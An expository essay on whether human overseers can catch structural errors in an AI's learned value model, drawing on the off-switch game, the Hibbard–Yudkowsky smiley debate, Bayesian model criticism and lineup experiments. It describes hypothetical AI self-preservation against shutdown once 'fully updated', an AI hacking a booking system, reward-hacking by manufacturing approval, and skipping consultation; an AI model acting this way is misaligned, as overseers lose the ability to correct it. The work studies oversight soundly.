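# Human overseers as outside critics of an AI's value model: when people can detect its structural errors

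## The claim that people can see errors an AI cannot

Value learning is research on having machines infer what people want from what they do, say and feel, so that programmers don't have to specify the objective themselves. The result is a value model, a representation of what people want that the machine uses to rank outcomes or actions. A capable machine will try to bring about whatever its model ranks highest, even if the model is wrong, so many researchers want people to keep the power to stop or correct it. They call it deference when a machine lets a person do this.

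The usual reason for an AI to defer to people is that they know what they want and the AI does not yet know. This reason weakens as the AI learns, but another might remain. If every hypothesis the AI considers is wrong, it can grow confident in one of them no matter how long it studies people, and a person who looks at the implications may immediately see that they are absurd. How often people catch such errors is an empirical question. Some of the evidence concerns models of human values, and much of it comes from statistics, price predictions and the game of Go, where researchers can count the errors that people catch and miss.

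### Smiles as a measure of what people want

Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made an early proposal for a value model in *Super-intelligent Machines*. He wanted to give machines emotions rather than fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because he thought rules were ambiguous and a clever machine would look for loopholes. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour produced it.

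Hibbard himself saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might score higher if unhappy people died, and he suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better pattern. He had worked out what would score well under a value model and rejected the answer on sight. Here, an alien conclusion is a result that follows from a value model but that nearly everyone whose values the model represents would reject on seeing it.

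Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found another in 2006. In a draft book chapter, he asked whether a machine with Hibbard's values, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley-faces. His *Magical Categories* later set out the reasoning. Suppose the training pictures show some smiles, along with frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A rule that accepts human smiles and rejects molecular smiley-faces fits those labels perfectly, but so does a rule that accepts both, because the set contains no molecular smiley-faces. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. A vast number of those sortings fit any realistic training set, and the one a machine adopts depends on how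 it generalises.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions behind this scenario contradictory because they require a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that any machine can tell the two pictures apart by their pixels, but that this doesn't settle whether it would classify both as "smile".

In *Re*, a mailing-list message of 15 June, Hibbard (2006) accepted the distinction and changed his argument. He wrote that people agree very broadly on what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as they do, provided that agreement with people is what reinforces its classifications. His argument depends mostly on this condition, since somebody has to build that reinforcement correctly. Yudkowsky's argument is also limited, because it shows that the training pictures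 leave the matter open but not that a machine would settle it badly.

Hibbard's intuition has held up better than one might expect. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards because it could not tell that anyone cared about it. Language models have largely removed that worry. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) said that Gemini, Google's model, clearly contains the knowledge that the owner probably wants the cards left alone. She now worries that developers train systems on a separate reward learned from human feedback instead of training them to optimise this knowledge. That reward can be wrong while the knowledge goes unused in the same system. Asking the model what people want is promising, in her view, but not yet dependable. She described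 a model that refused to make people falsely happy when a prompt asked for an explanation, but agreed to it when the prompt asked only for yes or no.

In current systems, an error "that an AI cannot see" is often one that its value model cannot detect, regardless of what the rest of the system contains.

More labelled pictures would fix part of the smiley problem. If the machine is trained on enough molecular smiley-faces labelled "no", it will stop counting them. More labels would not fix Yudkowsky's harsher example, which supposes a perfect recogniser that accepts every human smile and nothing else. A machine with enough power would then remove people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. Adjusting the recogniser would not help, because the fault lies in scoring the world by smiles at all. Statisticians call this kind of structural error misspecification. The form of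 the model is wrong, so no setting of its parameters is right and more data of the same kind does not remove the error.

### The off-switch game and the machine that has finished learning

The formal case for deference starts from the AI's uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action whose utility to a person, U, is known to the person but not to the robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or forbid it. Without the person, the best it can expect is max(E[U],0), where E[U] is the average of U over the robot's beliefs. A rational person forbids the action when U is negative and allows it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U,0)], which is never less than max(E[U],0). *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example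 from Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the 2016 paper, in which an assistant is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel and believes that U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, because Alice will say yes with probability 0.6 and an approved booking is worth 30 on average.

The robot gains from deferring to people only because it is unsure what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted this gain for bell-shaped beliefs, and it shrinks to zero as the beliefs narrow to a point. MIRI built an objection on this and named it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a comic dialogue. A machine has concluded that people want the universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour, and its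 best guess is blue. People rush to switch it off. By the logic of the game it should let them, since they know the colour and it does not. But it can instead ask them the colour, and when they answer red, it makes red paperclips. Once it has learned everything it considers worth knowing from people, it has no further use for them, and a machine that foresees this has a reason to protect itself beforehand.

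The machine no longer has an incentive to wait, but people would still benefit if it did. A person with a working switch would rightly use it to prevent the paperclips, red or blue. The reply to the objection is therefore that a machine with a wrong model keeps making errors after it has learned everything it can, and somebody outside the model might catch them.

A small simulation by Steinhardt and Evans illustrates how such a machine gets stuck. They call a model misspecified when the truth lies outside the family of models under consideration. In the simulation, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. She relaxes each day, and an algorithm uses her behavior to estimate how much the paper matters to her, assuming that she is rational apart from some random noise. A rational person who cared would start on the first day, so after six days the algorithm assigns a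 high probability to the paper being worth less to Alice than the effort of writing it. She then writes it on the last day. Because the algorithm's model doesn't include procrastination, it attributes her entire record to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A version that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring. The example is invented and very small, but the mechanism is general. A learner whose hypotheses are all wrong settles on whichever of them predicts the data best, and statisticians have an exact formula for where it ends up.

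Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that this can be fixed by adding procrastination, forgetfulness and other errors to the model one by one, because he doubts that the list has an end. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. A perfect predictor of human behaviour reproduces human mistakes. To act better than people do, the machine needs an account of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Predictive accuracy cannot supply that account, because one that misidentifies the mistakes may predict just as well. Christiano thinks that uncertainty about utility does not avoid the difficulty, because the machine must resolve its uncertainty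 by some rule, and that rule requires the same account of mistakes.

Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, disagrees about what the objection proves. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, which Astral Codex Ten published, he said that a machine could become certain of the paperclips only if its prior, or starting probabilities, assigned zero probability to every other human wish. On this view, fully updated deference is just the problem of a wrong prior, and a machine with a broad prior will keep asking permission and acting cautiously. He added that a slightly wrong prior would do little harm. If the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1%, people still receive at least 99.9% of the value they would have received under the true one, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

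Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops asking well before it is certain, once further evidence is no longer worth getting. He also expects any learning rule that people can now write down to settle on values far from human ones.

Despite the tone of their exchange, both sides accept that a machine with the truth in its prior and a sound way of learning would learn the truth, and that a machine without it might not let people switch it off. Neth cites Ryan Carey's examples of machines that ignore shutdown for this reason. The two sides differ on whether anyone can write an adequate prior. It is correct to call the problem a wrong prior, but that doesn't make the problem smaller, and Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect that first attempts will be wrong. Russell's 0.1% still matters because it separates errors by size. A small structural error may be harmless and invisible. The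 errors that would justify a permanent veto are large, and a large error is more likely to produce a conclusion that looks absurd.

### Three conditions

An outside critic is a person who judges an AI's conclusions using knowledge that its value model lacks. The claim is that such critics can detect structural errors in the value model that the AI cannot find itself, which gives the AI a reason to keep deferring to people even when it is no longer uncertain. This requires that people know things the value model does not contain, and that they see its conclusions in time and in a form they can judge.

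The most plausible part of the claim is that people know things the AI does not. Even Yudkowsky, a pessimist on these questions, grants that a person who first sees a molecular smiley-face knows at once that it should not count as a smile. That judgement draws on plans and desires that never affected the labels on the training pictures, so the machine could not have learned them from those labels. The extra knowledge can also be an ordinary fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew the utility function exactly might lack some key fact that the person has, and so choose a course that the person knows to be disastrous.

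People do not always have such knowledge, though. Yudkowsky's other example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman on life support. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks whether switching off her life support was murder. People could not tell at a glance either, and the question started new moral arguments among them. People can instantly recognize grotesque errors, but they may not recognize errors in cases that are merely unfamiliar. Some people also know less than the machine about the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and conclude that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

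A smiley-face is a very easy conclusion to judge because all of it is visible. In a harder case from Dragan, she asks an AI for a table at a full restaurant, and it breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's name with hers. She knows enough to object to this, but she approves because she sees only the reservation.

Approval is even less informative when a machine works to obtain it. In *Re*, a message of 5 June, Hibbard (2006) described a revised design from 2004 in which the machine keeps learning to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as the reinforcement. Yudkowsky responded that a powerful machine would mass-produce things that it classes as programmers saying "yes". People keep giving feedback under this design, but once their verdict is the quantity that the machine maximises, they no longer judge its model from outside.

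Yudkowsky worried most about timing. While a machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so its behaviour looks right and no one has anything to correct. In *Re*, his mailing-list reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the trouble comes later, when the machine can build molecular smiley-faces and people's frowns are negligible beside the number of smileys. He assumed that the machine would give no warning. Dragan's account of honest error is more hopeful. A system that sincerely believes people want what it is doing has no motive to hide it, so people should get many chances to object, provided that developers have trained it to ask for oversight on consequential decisions. Concealment is a strong temptation only for a system that pursues a goal it knows people would disapprove of. The outside critic therefore has the best chance against a machine that is sincerely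 mistaken, which is also the kind that the claim describes.

### When a veto pays

A person with a veto will sometimes stop sound actions, and those refusals cost something. The rule that follows is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are harmful errors, L the loss that people avoid by stopping one, and B the benefit that they forgo by stopping a sound action. The hit rate h is the share of real errors that the critic flags. The false-alarm rate f is the share of sound conclusions that the critic wrongly flags. If reviewing costs nothing, a veto pays when

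p·h·L > (1−p)·f·B

Suppose p = 0.02, L = 100, B = 1 and f = 0.1. If a critic catches half of the errors (h = 0.5), the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.098, so the veto's expected benefit is about ten times its expected loss. If the critic catches only one error in fifty (h = 0.02), the left side falls to 0.04, and people would do better without the veto. The break-even hit rate is 0.049, so when stakes are this high, the veto is worth having even if the critic misses most errors, provided they catch more than 4.9% of them.

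A critic's veto can improve results without making the machine worth running. With these numbers and no critic, the average proposal is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02. A critic who catches half of the errors raises that to about −0.12, which is much better but still worse than leaving the machine off. The hit rate has to exceed roughly 0.56 for the average proposal to have positive value.

A machine doing the same calculation may get a different answer. If it has fully updated on a wrong model, it can set p at zero. The left side is then zero whatever the hit rate, and every veto appears to do only harm. The rule is therefore for designers, who can estimate p from outside the model and have to build in deference that the machine's own calculation would not support.

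Setting p a little above zero may not be enough. Neth alters the hotel example so that the assistant's belief about U is uniform between −10 and 90, which makes it 90% sure that Alice wants the room. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer always matches her preference. But if her answer misleads with probability ε, in either direction, because she misspeaks or deceives herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%. This assistant would therefore book the room without asking Alice even if her answers were wrong only one time in fifty, an excellent record for a critic by most standards. Whether the assistant defers depends on its prior, and Neth presumes that a correct prior is as hard to specify as the correct reward function, a task the off-switch game was meant to spare designers.

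## How statisticians check a fitted model from outside

Statisticians usually fit a model that they know is partly false, compare its predictions with the data, and change it where the two disagree. They call this comparison model criticism, to distinguish it from estimating the model's parameters. The person who does it is an outside critic, and other people can test her objections because a statistical model's predictions can be checked against recorded data.

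### Box's loop

The statistician George Box set out this way of working in papers from the 1960s onwards. Box (1979) thought it fruitless to try to allow for every contingency in advance. He thought an analyst should start with a tentative model, analyse the data as if the model were true, and then criticise the model by looking at the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted predictions. If the residuals show a pattern, the analyst goes back and changes the model. The process can be short or long and involve one investigator or many. Box gave the discovery of the structure of DNA as an example.

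In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), Box matched criticism and estimation to two parts of the model itself. A Bayesian model gives a joint probability to the data y and the parameters θ, and this probability factors as

p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) · p(y)

The factor p(θ | y) is the posterior, the distribution over parameter values given the data, and the analyst uses it for estimation. The factor p(y) is the predictive distribution, the probability of the data under the model as a whole. The analyst uses it for criticism, because data that the model made very improbable are evidence against the model. The posterior can't provide this evidence, because its probabilities add up to one whatever the data are. It ranks the parameter values against one another but doesn't show how badly they all fit. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation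 and Model Criticism*, concluded that an analyst should use the posterior only after checks on the predictive distribution have failed to discredit the model.

*Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat* (Blei, 2014) draws on a 1976 paper by Box to revive the scheme for machine learning, and names it Box's loop. The analyst builds a model, infers its hidden quantities from the data and criticises the result, then either uses the model or revises it and repeats the process. One of Blei's examples is a model that sorts data points into a fixed number of groups. It will produce groups and their centres from any data, even if the data contain no groups or a different number of them, and nothing in the inference step signals the error.

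Blei separates criticism from model selection, in which an analyst picks the best of several candidates. Criticism needs no rival model, so an analyst can find out where a model fails before anyone has thought of a better one. Strict Bayesians object that anyone who thinks several models might be true should combine them into one larger model and compute with that, and under some theoretical frameworks criticism counts as incoherent. Blei steps outside the Bayesian framework anyway to criticize models. He also observes that the loop of building and criticizing models currently runs through the scientific community, where one group publishes a model and people outside that group often find out where it falls short.

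### The Bayesian principal–agent problem

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, use the principal–agent problem from economics to explain why someone has to check a model from outside. In that problem, a principal depends on an agent whose interests differ from hers and whom she cannot monitor perfectly. Here the principal is a scientist, and the agent she uses is an idealised Bayesian learner that software now often approximates. The agent has a fixed set of hypotheses and a prior over them, and it learns only by updating those probabilities on data. The trouble is that it can never come to believe anything its prior excludes, not that it is lazy or selfish, as an employee might be.

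Gelman and Shalizi have never seen a social science model that came close to containing the whole truth. However many versions they thought of, there were always others they had not considered. To add a "none of the above" hypothesis, the agent would need to know how probable the data are under it. Even if someone could supply that number, adding the hypothesis would generally change the other probabilities substantially.

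Theorems guaranteeing that a Bayesian learner will find the truth don't help here. The classical result, due to Joseph Doob, holds with probability one under the agent's own prior. An agent whose prior leaves out the truth can derive the same guarantee, and it assigns probability zero to the data on which the guarantee fails.

What such an agent does instead follows a formula. Let q be the process that really generates the data and n the number of observations. Take the probability of the data under q, divide it by their probability under hypothesis θ, and take the logarithm. The long-run average of this quantity per observation is d(θ), which is zero for a hypothesis that predicts as well as the truth and larger for one that predicts worse. (Gelman and Shalizi print the ratio the other way up, but the formula needs it this way round.) If d* is the smallest value that any available hypothesis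 reaches, then for large n

p(θ | y) ≈ p(θ) exp{−n(d(θ) − d*)}

Every hypothesis loses some credibility with each observation, and the formula depends only on how much more it loses than the best one. These differences add up, so the odds in favour of the leader grow exponentially. If two wrong hypotheses have d = 0.50 and d = 0.51, then after 1,000 observations the exponent is 10, and the odds favour the slightly better one by about 22,000 to 1. The odds would be the same with d = 5.00 and d = 5.01, although both hypotheses would predict far worse. Because d* cancels out, the agent's certainty measures only the leader's advantage over its rivals, not whether any of them is good.

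The hypothesis that the posterior favors is the closest to the data in terms of likelihood, but it may give inaccurate values for the parameters that a scientist cares about, and by other measures it may not even predict best. If several hypotheses tie, the posterior can move back and forth between them forever. Gelman and Shalizi say the damage from a wrong model can range from non-existent to profound, so the scientist has to check how serious it is. A value model is fitted to what people do, but its parameters of interest describe what they want. Steinhardt and Evans's algorithm, for example, fitted Alice's idle days but misjudged what she wanted.

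### Income and votes

Gelman and Shalizi describe a case from Gelman's own research, on how income affects votes in American presidential elections. He and his coworkers began with survey responses and the model

Pr(y = 1) = logit⁻¹(a_s + bx)

Here y = 1 is a vote for the Republican, x is family income in five categories coded from −2 to 2, and logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. Each state s has its own intercept a_s, which is positive for conservative Utah and negative for liberal California. The slope b has no subscript, so in this model income shifts votes equally in every state.

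The researchers then graphed each state's average response in each income category beside the fitted curve, and saw that the curves did not fit. They gave each state its own slope b_s, and the new model showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut. No value of the single slope b could have expressed this, and more survey responses would only have produced a more precise estimate of a compromise between the states. The researchers found the error by comparing the curves with the data, and never computed the probability that either model was true.

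The second model also failed to fit when the researchers made similar plots after the 2008 election and tried to separate ethnic groups. Months of further checking led them to a model that allows curves to bend and even reverse. Even then, New York voters in the second-lowest income category seemed to support John McCain much more than voters in the categories just above and below, which Gelman and Shalizi found possible but suspicious. They traced the pattern to the survey data, which the model had only partly smoothed, and wrote that the natural next step was to look at other surveys. An outside critic can often see that something is odd without knowing whether the fault lies in the model, the sample or her own expectations.

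The error in the voting case is a fairly good analogy for an error in a value model, which could just as easily assume that everyone weighs some good equally. The case is weaker evidence about critics, because these were experts examining a model they had built themselves, with data for each state in front of them. Only experiments can measure how often people in general notice such a misfit.

### The posterior predictive check

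A graph depends on the eye of whoever reads it. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, worked out a more formal version, the posterior predictive check, which compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. It goes as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a discrepancy T, a feature of the data that she wants the model to reproduce. It might be the largest value, or the spread within a group.
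2. She fits the model to the observed data y and draws a value of θ from the posterior.
3. With that θ she simulates a data set y_rep of the same size as y.
4. She computes T for the simulated data and for the real data.
5. She repeats the last three steps many times and records how often the simulated value is larger. This share estimates P(T(y_rep) > T(y) | y).

If large values of T indicate a poor fit, a share near zero means that the fitted model almost never produces data as extreme as the real data. A larger share means only that this feature of the data is unsurprising under the model. Gelman and Shalizi argue that this is evidence for the model only if the model would probably have failed the check had it been wrong. They already know that their models are false and that they could reject any of them with enough data, so their aim is to learn how a model fails and whether the failure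 would undermine their conclusions, rather than simply to reject it.

Blei's main example comes from Thomas Belin and Donald Rubin, who modelled how quickly schizophrenic and non-schizophrenic people respond in a psychological task. They simulated 200 data sets from their first model, each with 30 reaction times for each of six schizophrenics. They then compared three features of the simulated data with the real values: the largest and smallest variance among the schizophrenics, and the average variance within a person. The first model's simulations clearly did not match the real data, and Belin and Rubin went through four increasingly complex models before they settled on one. Blei points out that these features would have been hard to write into a model but were easy to compute from simulated data. Choosing T, the feature to compare, is therefore an easy way to bring in outside knowledge,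 because the analyst can say what the data ought to look like without saying how they arise.

A badly chosen test statistic T can still miss an obvious failure. Gelman and Shalizi mention models of social networks whose fitted versions produced two kinds of network, both very unlike any that researchers had observed. Averaged over both kinds, the fitted statistics matched the real data exactly. Such a model would have passed a check of that average, even though an analyst who looked at a single simulated network would have rejected it.

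### A machine that learns about tea

The numbers in this example are invented. A machine learns how hot a drinker likes her tea by offering her pairs of cups 5°C apart. She chooses ten times from each of four pairs: 40 and 45°C, 45 and 50°C, 50 and 55°C, and 55 and 60°C. The machine assumes that her liking rises in a straight line with temperature, and that the log odds of her choosing the hotter cup equal the difference in liking.

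She picks the hotter cup in 36 of the 40 choices, so the odds are 9 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, and dividing it by the five-degree gap between the cups gives a fitted slope of 0.44 per degree. Going from 60 to 95°C takes seven more five-degree steps, and on a straight line each step multiplies the odds by 9. The machine therefore calculates odds of 9⁷, or about 4.8 million to 1, that she prefers tea at 95°C to tea at 60°C. This is an alien conclusion, because tea at 95°C scalds.

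An analyst might first check the model with T as the total number of times the cooler cup won, which is 4. Data simulated at the fitted slope contain four or more such exceptions about 58% of the time, so the model passes. But if all four exceptions fall among the ten hottest pairs, the analyst can detect the error by using the number of exceptions in those pairs as T. The expected number there under the model is one, and the probability of four or more is about 0.013 with the slope fixed at its estimate. (A full check also lets the slope vary over its posterior, which raises the probability to about 0.025 under a flat prior on the slope.) This second check gives the analyst good reason to doubt the straight line.

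But the exceptions might fall evenly, one at each step. Then the straight line fits her choices between 40 and 60°C well, and no reasonable check on these 40 choices will find a fault. Another thousand choices in the same range wouldn't help. Yet any tea drinker would immediately reject the machine's conclusion about 95°C, even though there are no data at that temperature.

The drinker has worked out what the machine's assumptions imply and compared this with what she already knows about hot drinks. This is closer to checking the implications of a prior than to a posterior predictive check, which needs data and a well-chosen T, neither of which she has used. Box's predictive distribution p(y) describes the data to expect before any are collected, and Gelman and Shalizi also treat the prior as an assumption whose consequences an analyst should work out and check. But they ultimately check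 against data, while the drinker relies on her memory.

The analogy between statisticians and critics of a value model is only partial. The statistical cases show that people outside a model can find errors that updating will never remove. They do not show how reliable a person's judgement is without data, and a value model's most dangerous conclusions are likely to concern situations nobody has yet faced. Checking a model against data and judging it without data do overlap in the choice of T. An analyst would look at the hottest pairs separately only if she already suspected that tea can be too hot, in which case she could have rejected 95°C without the check.

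### Using the data twice

Many statisticians complain that posterior predictive checks miss too many errors. The analyst tests the model on the same data used to fit it, so the model has already been adjusted to match them. Moran, Cunningham and Blei warn in *Posterior Predictive Null Checks* (2021) that this can lead to overconfidence in a false model. If a check is well calibrated, a true model will produce a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of data sets, below 0.10 in 10%, and so on. María Jesús Bayarri and James Berger, and separately James Robins and colleagues, showed that posterior predictive p-values do not follow this pattern, so it is hard to say which values should count as surprising. The checks raise few alarms, which gives them a low false-alarm rate and a low hit rate.

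The check on the total in the tea example is an extreme case of low power. The machine derived its slope from the total, so simulated totals will centre on the real one whatever the drinker chose. *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) records a talk in which Gelman replies that this kind of low power is not a problem, because it only shows that the model fits that aspect of the data almost automatically. He is right about what the result means, but low power becomes a problem when someone takes a pass as evidence that the model is sound, and a developer who wants to release a system has an incentive to do so.

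One remedy is to fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest. Moran and colleagues use a version of this, but their own example shows that a wrong model can still pass. They generated points on a plane in three clusters, which anyone can see in the plot, and fitted models with one, two, three and four clusters. Their test statistic, T, measured how probable each model made the held-out points. All four models passed. The one-cluster model passed because its single cluster could stretch to cover all the points.

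Holding out data avoided using the same data to both fit and check the model, but T still could not detect the clusters. The plot worked better here than the check, though a value model has far too many dimensions to plot. Held-out data would not help with the tea machine either if they came from the same range of 40 to 60°C.

### Could the model check itself?

Gelman and Shalizi call this kind of checking non-Bayesian because the scientist steps outside the probabilities that the model can compute. The psychologist John Kruschke disagrees in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (2013). He accepts that checks are important for moving beyond an initial set of models, but he objects to the p-value, the probability that the check produces, because it depends on an arbitrary test statistic T and does not help the analyst decide what to do next.

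Kruschke made his case with 50 simulated data points, to which he fitted a straight line with bell-shaped noise. The points visibly curved upwards. He defined a statistic, T, that measured curvature from the two end points and the two middle points, and the check gave a probability of 0.116, which is not low enough to reject the line. He then added a squared term to the model and a form of noise that allows outliers. The estimate for the squared term was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which clearly showed the curve. This enlarged model was the one that had generated the data. Kruschke still looked for a flaw in it, thought he saw a slight twist in the outliers, and defined a new T to measure it. This check gave a probability of 0.032, which is low enough by the usual standard to reject the model, even though it was the true one.

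The first of these results is a little unfair to posterior predictive checks, since a T that uses only four points out of 50 is bound to be noisy. The second is more worrying, because an analyst who searches through enough discrepancies will find one that fails. In the tea example, even if the straight line were true, an analyst who checked all four temperature steps and reported the worst would find four or more exceptions at one of them about 5% of the time. The 0.013 figure is fair only if she had a reason beforehand to look at the hottest pairs. An outside critic of a value model can raise false alarms in the same way, and critics who dislike a conclusion are the most likely to keep searching.

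Kruschke recommends adding the suspected structure to the model and testing it against the data. The tea machine could add a squared term, so that liking may rise and then fall with temperature. If the exceptions cluster among the hottest pairs, the fitted curve will bend down near 60°C, and the machine will no longer conclude that the drinker prefers 95°C. If the exceptions are spread evenly, the data can't determine the bend. In that case, a rough calculation with flat priors gives a drop in the machine's confidence in that conclusion from near certainty to about 80%. The machine would still be wrong, but its uncertainty would give it a reason to ask first in the off-switch game. Someone must still think of adding the squared term.

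Gelman and Shalizi replied to Kruschke in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013). They reject his view that penalising complex models is desirable, but they concede much of the rest in a thought experiment about an AI that does Bayesian data analysis. The AI could do inference easily, and they can just about picture it building larger models from a set of basic parts. But they do not see how it would judge whether simulated data look like the real data without a "homunculus", a little person inside it to compare them. They say Kruschke may be right that this judgement could itself be Bayesian, and they would like to see someone automate it. They also admit to Deborah Mayo, another commentator, that they have no settled rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to matter.

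If someone automated the homunculus, the outside critic would not have to be a person, though any critic would still have its own limits. A critic is useful because she can recognise patterns the fitted model cannot express, and another program, or another part of the same system, might do that too. Dragan's point about Gemini and the house of cards suggests that some of what this would require already exists.

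Kruschke suggests that people who see a pattern in residuals are themselves choosing from a library of patterns, some of which they consider more likely than others. He cites experiments in which people learned how one quantity depends on another, and their answers were then used to teach the next learners. Within a few generations the relationship became a straight line, whatever it had been at the start. People therefore seem to favour the assumption that caused the tea machine's error, and they may be slow to question a straight line until someone extends it to 95°C.

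## Experiments on how well people notice a wrong model

The twist Kruschke saw in his outliers was an accident of the sample. People see patterns in almost any scatter of points, so a critic who says a plot looks wrong may have found a structural error or be reading meaning into noise. Researchers have to tell these cases apart before they can measure how often people catch a wrong model.

### The lineup

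In *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (2009), Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed a procedure that works like a police identity parade. An analyst fits a model and plots its residuals. She simulates 19 sets of residuals as they would look if the model were right, plots them in the same way, and places the real plot randomly among them. Someone who has never seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different.

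If the model is right, the real plot is just another random draw, so the viewer has a one in twenty chance of picking it. The false-alarm rate is therefore 5%, however suspicious the viewer is. A lineup is in effect a posterior predictive check that doesn't require choosing a discrepancy measure beforehand, although someone still has to decide what to plot.

One viewer's pick is weak evidence, so researchers usually show the same lineup to many people. Loy, Hofmann and Cook (2017), in *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, showed 73 viewers a lineup testing a model of exam results at 65 inner-London schools. The model let schools differ in their average results but assumed that a pupil's score on a reading test mattered equally at all of them. This is the same kind of error as the single slope in Gelman's first model of income and votes. Eleven viewers picked the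 real plot, while guessing would have produced three or four. When the researchers let the slope vary between schools and made a new lineup, none of 64 viewers picked the real plot.

About 85% of the first group missed the error, but the group as a whole detected it. If the viewers had all guessed independently, the probability of 11 or more being right would have been about 0.001. Loy and colleagues give a more cautious figure of 0.017, because people who look at the same 19 simulated plots do not guess independently. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018) point out in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* that one of those 19 may by chance look stranger than the real plot. They suggest using many viewers and giving them different sets of simulated plots.

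Without the simulated plots for comparison, even experts raise false alarms. Loy and colleagues discussed four residual plots with other statisticians and found that all four could pass as signs of a faulty model, though only one was. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, examined ten lineup experiments and found that viewers differed substantially in skill, while age, gender and education had little effect. Practice may not help much either, since people got faster but no more accurate over a series of ten lineups.

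### People against the standard tests

In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2024) compared human viewers with the numerical tests statisticians use to detect faulty models. They recruited participants online and showed each one 20 lineups. After excluding 11 people who failed attention checks, they had 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups by 443 participants. Participants could pick one plot, several or none, and gave a reason for each choice.

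The researchers simulated all the data, so they knew what was wrong with each model. In some lineups the model was a straight line but the true relationship was curved, in the shape of a U, an S, an M or three U's in a row. In others the model assumed that the scatter in the data was the same everywhere, but it grew towards one side or both. The data sets had 50, 100 or 300 points, and the defects ranged from obvious to almost invisible.

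The conventional check for curvature is the RESET test, which adds powers of the model's predictions to the model and tests whether they improve the fit. For uneven scatter, it is the Breusch–Pagan test, which tests whether the squared residuals depend on the predictors. The main comparison uses lineups with evenly spread model predictions, each judged by 11 people. Their combined judgements rejected the model in 32% of the curvature lineups, while the RESET test rejected it in 69%. In the uneven-scatter lineups, the combined judgements rejected the model in 56% and the Breusch–Pagan test in 76%.

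All these models were wrong, so the percentages are hit rates for panels of 11 people, not for individuals. They also depend on how faint the researchers made the defects. Comparing the panels with the tests is more informative, and the comparison favours the tests. The panels caught no defect in the curvature lineups that the RESET test had missed, and only one of the 33 in the uneven-scatter lineups that the Breusch–Pagan test had missed.

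The tests had an advantage, though, because the researchers matched each one to the defect it was designed to find. The tests usually miss other defects unless they are very strong. Even the RESET test lost much of its power on the three U's, because its standard setting adds powers only up to the fourth. The viewers were not told which defect to look for, and they found the M as easily as the S. Li and colleagues also tried to bring the tests' decisions closer to people's by requiring stronger evidence to reject a model. The decisions still did not match, so people are doing something other than applying the same test more cautiously.

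Nobody has a list of the ways a value model can be wrong, or tests for them, so a critic who can work without a list is useful even if she misses many errors. But lineups measure only part of what an outside critic offers. Researchers remove axis labels and titles so that viewers judge the shape alone, and viewers who don't know what the points represent can't use outside knowledge. The tea drinker in the earlier example used such knowledge when she rejected the machine's conclusion, because she knew the numbers were temperatures.

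### Small misfits and large consequences

Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that people are less sensitive than conventional tests. With enough data, a conventional test will reject a model for a defect too slight to affect any conclusion drawn from the model. On their logarithmic scale of defect strength, the RESET test tended to reject models with defects of about 2 or more, while people tended to reject those with defects of about 3.25 or more. After looking at example plots, they suggest that curvature is not a serious problem until about 3 or 3.5, so they think people start rejecting models at roughly the right point.

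This argument is a little circular, because they judged by eye which defects matter and then credited the human eye with finding them. They do say that further work is needed to establish how much misfit is too much.

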